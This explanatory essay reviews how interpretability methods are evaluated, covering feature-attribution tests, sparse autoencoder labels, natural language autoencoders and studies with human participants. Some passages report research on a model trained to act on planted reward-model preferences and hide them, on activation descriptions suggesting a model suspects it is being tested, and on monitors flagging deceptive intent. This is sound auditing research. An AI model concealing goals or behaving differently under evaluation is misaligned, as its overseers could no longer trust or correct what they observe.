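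In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed another remedy, called remove and retrain. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest from every example in the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples altered in the same way, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed inputs held useful information. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of method and amount of data removed.

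*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment that used retraining to test how well explanation methods rank pixels by importance. On a dataset of small photographs, three methods, including the popular Integrated Gradients, performed poorly. Up to 70 per cent of the pixels could be removed, starting with those the methods ranked highest, before accuracy fell, so those pixels were apparently not needed to classify the images. Removing the pixels chosen by other methods reduced accuracy more.

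In the same experiment, smoothing one method's heatmaps improved its results to about the level of the best methods. Smoothing a finished heatmap can't add information about the model, so the improvement must have come from something other than greater faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; newer version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test.

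A more basic objection is that retraining produces different models from the one that needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the results therefore tell us more about which inputs are informative in the dataset than about which ones the original model uses. Suppose a bank's model uses only savings, and applicants with high savings nearly always have high incomes. If we remove savings and retrain, the new model can use income instead and be almost as accurate. The test would then suggest that savings were unimportant, even though the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every input in a redundant set had been removed, so retraining brings back the either-or problem in another form.

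### Heatmaps that ignore the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so a faithful explanation of its output should change. Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, and also trained networks on examples with random labels. According to Picard and colleagues, the experiments exposed methods whose heatmaps depended on the image but revealed little about the model. Such a heatmap might convincingly trace the outline of a dog, yet trace the same outline after the network's weights were randomized.

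More recent results are better, at least for some methods. Møller and colleagues compared heatmaps from trained and randomised networks for nine methods, using 100 images. On a scale where 1 means the two heatmaps rank the pixels identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, the average results ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, so the heatmaps from all nine methods depended substantially on the model.

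However, a method can pass this check and still describe the model incorrectly. For example, a faulty method might compute the right contributions for the loan model but swap them, assigning 4 to income and 2 to savings. Its numbers would change if we randomised the model's weights, so it would pass, even though it would be wrong about every model. The check can only expose explanations that have nothing to do with the model.

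### Explanations that disagree

Two attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model, which may make the flaws in each test more worrying. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, a name associated with a paper that Krishna and colleagues first released in 2022. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) still lists it as a fundamental open challenge.

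Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For the loan model, Saliency assigns 2 to income and 1 to savings, which are the weights in the formula, while SHAP assigns 2 and 4.

In a large network, such a difference is harder to tell from an error. Going with the result most methods agree on wouldn't help much, since several methods may share the same baseline or flaw.

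### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even an attribution that a method has computed perfectly can fail to answer the question its reader has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about small changes to one input, such as whether a loan applicant's score would rise or fall if she earned slightly more. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

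- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input receives the attribution it would receive if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline cases lie outside the small range that the reader is asking about. Second, the set of possible models includes models that behave in each of the ways the reader is trying to tell apart, and that continue outside the small range in a few straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

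Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the two behaviours from the attribution alone obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the reader wants to know whether the score rises or falls. Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule gives the correct answer across all models whose score rises, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability across all models whose score falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

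An example with a single input shows why. Suppose the baseline income is £20,000, the applicant earns £30,000, and two models both give a score of 5 at the baseline and 9 at her income. Completeness requires an attribution of 9 − 5 = 4 for both. But the first model's score rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at 10 for £28,000 and is falling by £30,000. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, and she can't tell from the attribution which model she faces. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich set of models contains one for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant's income.

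This worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing about single pixels in images.

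The theorem has limits. All the common methods recover a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The gradient, the slope that Saliency uses, correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem also doesn't make SHAP's numbers false. In the income example, 4 is the correct difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what a pay rise would do.

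Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. For our applicant, a single counterfactual with a slightly higher income would be enough. Harder questions need more runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to discover, with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels in a watermark, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

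Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. Suppose a bank's model uses income and savings, which carry almost the same information. Training may produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it can change when the bank retrains. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

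Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. A bank could use this to learn which inputs matter across the models it might have trained. It is less useful to someone refused a loan by one of those models, because that model may have relied on income even if others did not.

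### Building explanations to win the test

Goodhart's law is a concern for these tests too, because designers can optimize for a high score directly. Møller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce heatmaps with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. Its average score across four image models was 0.494, compared with 0.455 for the next best method. It ranked first on three of the models and fifth on the other.

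Møller and colleagues present the direct optimisation as a merit, since if these scores measure faithfulness, it makes sense to maximise them instead of hoping that some other procedure will do so by accident. As precautions, they trained with three different baselines and varied the number of inputs removed. The resulting heatmaps passed the randomisation check and changed less than those from competing methods when noise was added to the images.

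But the higher score is weak evidence that the heatmaps describe the models better, because a network that had learned to exploit a flaw in the test would also score higher. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) describes one such flaw. A method could select pixels whose removal creates unnatural patterns, so that the model's confidence falls because the image looks strange rather than because the evidence has gone. The randomisation check wouldn't rule this out, since the patterns that confuse a trained network probably differ from those that confuse a randomised one.

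The optimisation also relies on an assumption behind most heatmaps, that a single ranking of inputs works however many of them are kept. A model might award 5 points for high savings and 20 points for having both a high income and a permanent job, but nothing for income or job alone. The best single input to keep is then savings, and the best pair is income and job. No ranking can put savings first and also have income and job as its top two. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models, although their method can still run without it.

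### Tasks with a known right explanation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know the right explanation in advance. In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and feet. To find out how much a model relies on the wings, researchers remove them, fill the space with the background and measure the change in the output. They can then compare this change with the importance that a heatmap gives to the wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered bird resembles images the model was trained on.

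A faithful explanation shows which features the model relies on, even if they are the wrong ones. If a model learned to identify a bird species by its feet when it should have used the beak, the heatmap should mark the feet.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach in September 2026 to black-and-white silhouettes, tables of numbers and time series. They made the time series by tracing each bird's outline and recording its distance from a central point, so that removing a wing changed a particular stretch of the series. They then tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. One of their measures, called similarity, is 1 when the method's distribution of importance matches the known answer perfectly. These were the best and worst results:

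| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

No method did well on every kind of data tested. The rankings also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but came first by a wide margin on a second measure, of whether the method gives relevant regions more importance than randomly chosen ones. LIME mostly separated the bird from the background but divided the importance poorly among the bird's parts.

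Gradient's near-perfect result on tables is somewhat suspect. Each input in that task could take values in steps of one hundredth, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined its true importance as the change in output when it fell by one step. This is almost the same as the slope, which is what Gradient computes. By that definition, the true importances in the loan model would be 2 for income and 1 for savings. SHAP's answer of 2 and 4 would have a similarity of only about 0.67, even though it correctly explains the applicant's difference from the average. The experiment shows that Gradient describes small changes well, but it doesn't establish that Gradient is the most faithful method.

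Removing one part at a time also brings back the either-or problem. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings, removing only one may not change its prediction, so the supposedly correct explanation would give both an importance of zero. Researchers could also remove parts in pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Despite these weaknesses, artificial tasks are a good way to find faults. When a method fails on a simple silhouette, with familiar inputs and a clearly defined answer, users have reason to doubt it on medical scans. Success is less informative, because real photographs don't come with separable parts, real data contain many more inputs that can replace each other, and few models have been trained on examples with pieces missing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat these benchmarks as a complement to tests in real applications.

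### Recording what a test assumes

Since every test depends on choices like these, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that researchers publish an evaluation card with each new test. The card would state what property the test is meant to measure, on what kinds of model and data, and under what assumptions. It would also describe how a method could score well without being any better, when the test is known to fail, and what to do if its results conflict with those of other tests.

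An example card for the deletion test lists the assumption that the baseline is meaningful and doesn't break the model, the risk that methods will exploit out-of-distribution images, and the known failure with correlated inputs. It advises against using the test alone unless researchers have compensated for unfamiliar images. When deletion and insertion disagree, it recommends prioritizing deletion if the purpose is to find inputs the model can't work without, as in a safety audit.

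The proposal would take little effort to adopt, and it could make selective reporting easier to spot. A bank that claimed a good deletion score would have to say which baseline it had used, and a regulator could repeat the test with another. However, the cards are only a proposal, and their usefulness would depend heavily on how carefully people filled them in. The example treats a high deletion score as good, although a low score is good under the usual definition. The template has no line for recording which direction is better.

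## Scoring explanations of a language model's inner workings

Feature attributions show which inputs affected an output, but not what the network did with them. To find out, researchers label the network's internal units, which can be single neurons or internal features, with descriptions such as "active on legal text". People can't label millions of units by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses language models to write and score the labels.

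### How language models score labels

Bills and colleagues used a procedure of this kind in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023):

1. A language model reads passages that made the unit active and writes a label.
2. Another language model sees only the label and some passages, and predicts how active the unit will be on them.
3. The score is how closely these predictions match the unit's real activity.

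This is close to a test of simulatability, except that a language model replaces the person and predicts the behavior of one unit instead of the whole model. Its main strength is that it can show when a label is bad.

Researchers often apply such scores to sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a larger network's activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for these autoencoders, give the basic version as

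*h* = ReLU(*W*_E *x* + *b*_E)

*x̂* = *W*_D *h* + *b*_D

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁

Here *x* is a list of activations from the language model, *h* is a longer list giving the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the parameters (each *W* and *b*) to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the error in rebuilding *x*, and the second is a penalty for active features, which keeps most of *h* at zero. The loss doesn't measure whether people can name the features, so researchers check that afterwards. In SAEBench's version of the label test, a language model only has to identify which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.

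### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Suppose a unit responds to numbered clauses and steps, and is active on 1,000 passages in a large collection. The 50 passages that activate it most strongly all come from contracts, so a language model shown only those passages explains the unit as "active on legal text". Of the other 950 passages, 150 are legal and 800 come from recipes, manuals and the rules of games.

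We can test the label on 50 passages that activate the unit and 50 that don't, none of which are legal:

| Active passages in the test | Active passages predicted correctly | Inactive passages predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 drawn at random from all 1,000 | about 10 | 50 | about 60% |

The label looks perfect in the first test even though it misses 800 of the 950 weaker cases. The second test reveals these misses, so Karvonen and colleagues include passages that activate a feature at different strengths.

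*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of a model's neuron activations and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is a good reason to give weak activity less weight. But the experiment compared activations across many neurons, so it doesn't show that a particular unit's weaker responses are unimportant. The few dozen examples that a person might read are also a tiny share of even the strong responses.

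An interpretability illusion occurs when a label fits the examples someone has checked but is wrong about the unit. A wider sample from the same data doesn't always reveal the error. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The labels "doctor" and "male" would score equally well on these texts, but only "doctor" implies that the model infers gender from profession. To tell the two apart, researchers need texts about female doctors or men with other jobs.

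Sparse autoencoders can also produce features with gaps that are hard to notice. The penalty on active features is lower with one feature for "pig" and another for "mammals except pigs" than with both "pig" and "mammal" active for every pig. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the resulting "feature absorption" might produce a feature that activates on 95 per cent of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5 per cent. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature will not see the gap. Adding random passages as controls would rarely reveal it either, because if a tenth of all words start with S, the feature misses only about one word in 200.

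An accurate label doesn't show that the autoencoder has found a feature the network uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained autoencoders on label scores. A random mixture of activations may respond to text that is easy to describe, so a high label score is weak evidence that training the autoencoder achieved anything.

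### Whether a unit has the effect its label implies

Labels usually describe what makes a unit active, but people may read them as descriptions of what the unit does. The label "Active on legal text" could be accurate even if the unit has almost no influence on what the model writes about law. To test that influence, researchers have to change the unit's activity and observe the output.

SAEBench includes a test called RAVEL, which checks whether changing certain features in a model changes one fact about a city without changing others. Researchers take feature values from the model's processing of "Tokyo" and insert some of them while it processes "Paris". If the chosen features represent only a city's country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

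Lee and colleagues report that adjusting a feature may work on some inputs but fail or have side effects on others. Because one feature can affect several behaviours, and several features can affect the same behaviour, it is hard to say which feature is responsible for a behaviour. In one case they cite, researchers used text formatted as chats to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A label such as "refusal" would need to include the kind of text on which researchers had tested it.

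### Whether better scores bring better results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. Developers had mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but the researchers found that gains on such proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reconstructing activations but much better at keeping concepts separate.

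Label scores had a similar problem. As the autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, label scores generally improved, while feature absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. The larger autoencoders would have looked better overall if judged only by label scores.

However, some of the measures used in these comparisons are flawed. Chanin, who worked on SAEBench, later audited six of its measures. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the features linked to gender. Chanin tested it on artificial data whose true features were known. An autoencoder built to recover those features perfectly scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. At some settings, scores on this measure and a second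 one, targeted probe perturbation, also fell as training continued. Chanin advises against using either measure.

The finding about practical performance is therefore less secure, but it doesn't depend on those two measures alone. Matryoshka also did best on RAVEL, on absorption, and on a test of whether single features identify concepts such as sentiment. Chanin found that this last kind of test tracked the true features reasonably well. Most of the eight measures are still laboratory tests, so "practical performance" here doesn't mean success at a real job.

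In the audit, Chanin measured the label score five times on one autoencoder with different random choices. It averaged 0.839 and varied by only about half a per cent. But the features in the artificial data had no meaning in words, so the audit couldn't establish whether a higher label score indicates a better autoencoder.

### Tools that turn activations into paragraphs

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole list of activations at once, so nobody has to label units one by one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score how well one model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activations from the text that another, the verbaliser, wrote about them:

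fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the average activations)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. The evaluated autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text's fluency is evidence only of its plausibility. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the user is a lawyer" whenever the model represented its input as a test, and at no other time. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly from a false statement.

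Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so any hidden code probably doesn't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase of "the user is a lawyer" would still work as a code, so these checks don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. Both models start as copies of an ordinary language model and are first trained on ordinary summaries, which makes it likely, but doesn't guarantee, that words keep roughly their usual meanings.

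The descriptions contain many false statements. One wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All of these results concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was thinking could be more or less accurate, and nobody can check them in the same way.

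Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence for one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Claude's activations indicated this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known programming test, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The difference could reflect the way test questions are written. The researchers got better evidence by altering the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. The descriptions then mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. The researchers conclude that the method can be used to compare situations, but not to determine the probability that a model believes it is in a test.

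They also edited a description and converted the edited version back into activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. When they changed the rabbit references to mice and adjusted the model's activations to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time and sometimes in garbled sentences. The description had therefore captured something that influenced how the line ended, though perhaps not the whole plan.

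More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several abilities during training on a small model, Qwen3-8B. All improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book had been written, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. This fits Goodhart's law, since a detail that helps an investigator may do little to rebuild the activations, and further training can then crowd it out.

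Researchers disagree about whether training also increases false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that false claims increased with training in three families of open models. They curbed the increase by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing addressed false claims more directly, by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they limited it to the last 50 rounds, and accuracy improved substantially. Because the reward covers only claims that can be checked, it may not make other claims more accurate.

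### Finding a motive planted in a model

Some researchers test whether a description helps someone find a known flaw, rather than whether it is right in every detail. They train the flaw into a model and give investigators different tools to find it. In a simple version, the flaw is a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models trained to conceal a word with those of the original models, described the differences in text, and recovered the word for most of the models.

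Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

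The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experimental condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these preferences as documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Before that, two of the researchers graded 22 by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until its judgements matched theirs.

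Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The researchers also helped the tool by applying it to a layer of the network where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search just the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

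A win rate also leaves out false alarms. An agent that accused every model of trying to please its reward model would have won every time here, but would be useless in practice. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include models with no planted motive and count how often the agent accuses them. They would also need to test other kinds of flaws, because this model was trained on documents that described its flaw, which probably made the flaw easier to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be unable to express some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

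A win also doesn't show that the descriptions were faithful. An agent that checks its leads by talking to the model could win with one correct hint among many false statements. Because the investigators were AI agents, the experiment provides no direct evidence about how well people would use the same descriptions, or whether they would notice the false ones.

### Scientific standards or practical use first

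Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to meet three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that it holds across repeated analyses and on new kinds of data. It should also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in situations they haven't yet tried. Lee and colleagues judged four common families of methods and found that none met all three. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

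The newer tools are also weak at prediction. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An explanation of why a model acted should help with such predictions, which are close to what simulatability measures.

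Other researchers put usefulness ahead of a complete explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving safety problems directly. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes judging progress by tasks researchers can test on today's models. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and partly because investigators need to explain real incidents of misbehaviour.

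The two positions are compatible when researchers can check what a tool suggests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred, on slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. The descriptions were useful as a lead, and the search for those examples could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

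They conflict more when a description is the only evidence. If a monitor reports that a model intends to deceive its user, there may be no document or visible behaviour to check the claim against. The reader then has to rely on how often such claims have been right before, which a test that counts only successful investigations doesn't measure.

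## Testing explanations on people

Researchers could find out whether short explanations are clearer than long ones by giving people both kinds and measuring what happens, but they seldom do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of all the explainable AI papers, had tested an explanation on people.

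The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and so missed any experiment that an abstract described in different terms. They cite a review by Nauta and colleagues that found tests with users in one in five of 300 conference papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues' more recent figure was 11 per cent.

Many of the 128 experiments were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, yes or no, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative. At the 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues describe, Stumpf said the field still lacks consistent measures of how explanations affect people, and Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers have rarely repeated each other's studies.

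### Eight versions of one method

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scores predict what people find clear and useful. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which SHAP computes by adding the inputs in every order and averaging each input's contribution. The versions differ in what replaces the inputs not yet added.

The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on income and one on maternal health. The screen showed the model's risk score and, except in a comparison condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants marked each case as a risk or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear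 or confusing. The layout never changed, so any difference between versions should come from which inputs the chart showed and their numbers.

The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Accuracy and confidence are compared with seeing no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

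| What replaces a missing input | Deletion score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average value | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values taken together from a past case | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values taken separately from past cases | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
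| Values from similar past cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the decision | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from past cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. If people were right in 80 per cent of cases without an explanation, odds ratios of 0.76 and 1.19 would mean they were right in about 75 and 83 per cent with one. Both results are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The margin of error for the best version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain.

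Confidence rose with every version, though Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out three, with odds ratios from 1.49 to 1.58. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50 per cent chance of reporting strong confidence to about 61 per cent. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. The warning is reasonable, but to establish automation bias they would need to show that participants accepted more of the model's mistakes, not just that they felt more confident.

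The automatic scores were poor predictors of clarity. Replacing missing inputs with zero scored best on the deletion test, but participants were least likely to call this version clear. The version built from past cases with chosen outputs was the sparsest, concentrating the attribution on the fewest inputs. It scored best on the insertion test, but participants found it confusing too. Across individual cases, no automatic score predicted greater clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when explanations were sparser.

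These results show that the deletion test can't replace readers' opinions. The test may still measure faithfulness, since an explanation can be both faithful and confusing. The finding about sparsity is limited because every chart showed four inputs, however many the full explanation contained. Sparse explanations might have had more of an advantage if participants had seen the whole list.

### A leaderboard that lost touch with its readers

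*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in question answering. Systems in the HotpotQA benchmark answer a question using ten Wikipedia articles and explain the answer by picking out the sentences that support it. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, with five people per system. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the systems in the same order. One artificial system repeated the annotators' answers and sentences. It had a perfect score but ranked in the middle for usability, just below a system that gave the right answer with every sentence from all ten articles.

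The leaderboard score also predicted the ratings less well over time. Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation started out moderate and later fell, in some cases below zero. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, since developers were competing on that score. The evidence is thin because it comes from only ten real systems with five raters each. Later systems may also have been so alike that raters couldn't tell them apart.

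Expert readers can disagree with automatic scores as well. *Vichara* (2026) presents a system that predicts and explains the judgments of Indian appeal courts. One language model's explanations scored higher on automatic metrics, but legal experts preferred those of another.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

People's ratings of an explanation are only a stand-in for how they use it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed how much the two can differ. A simulated AI advised participants on whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its advice with four photographs of similar meals for half of the meals, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

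In one experiment, a test of simulatability, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and the AI's explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
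| Trust, out of 5 | Similar meals 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Similar meals 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with both | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | Similar meals 40%, ingredients 41% | Similar meals 63%, ingredients 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they judged the meals, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in accuracy, and one who asked users which explanation they liked would have chosen the one that was worse for catching mistakes.

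Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when they are making their own decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging the meals, and eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Thinking aloud is a standard method for studying software, but observing people this way can change the result.

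The difference in catching mistakes is based on only about three mistakes per person for each kind of explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which few researchers in the field have done.

### Choices that change the result

Even experiments on real decisions can reach opposite conclusions. Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases, and concluded that explanations significantly improved their accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15 per cent of the purchases instead of 50, and analysts could refer a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured lost revenue instead of accuracy,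 counting an approved fraudulent purchase as a loss of three times its value and a refused genuine purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

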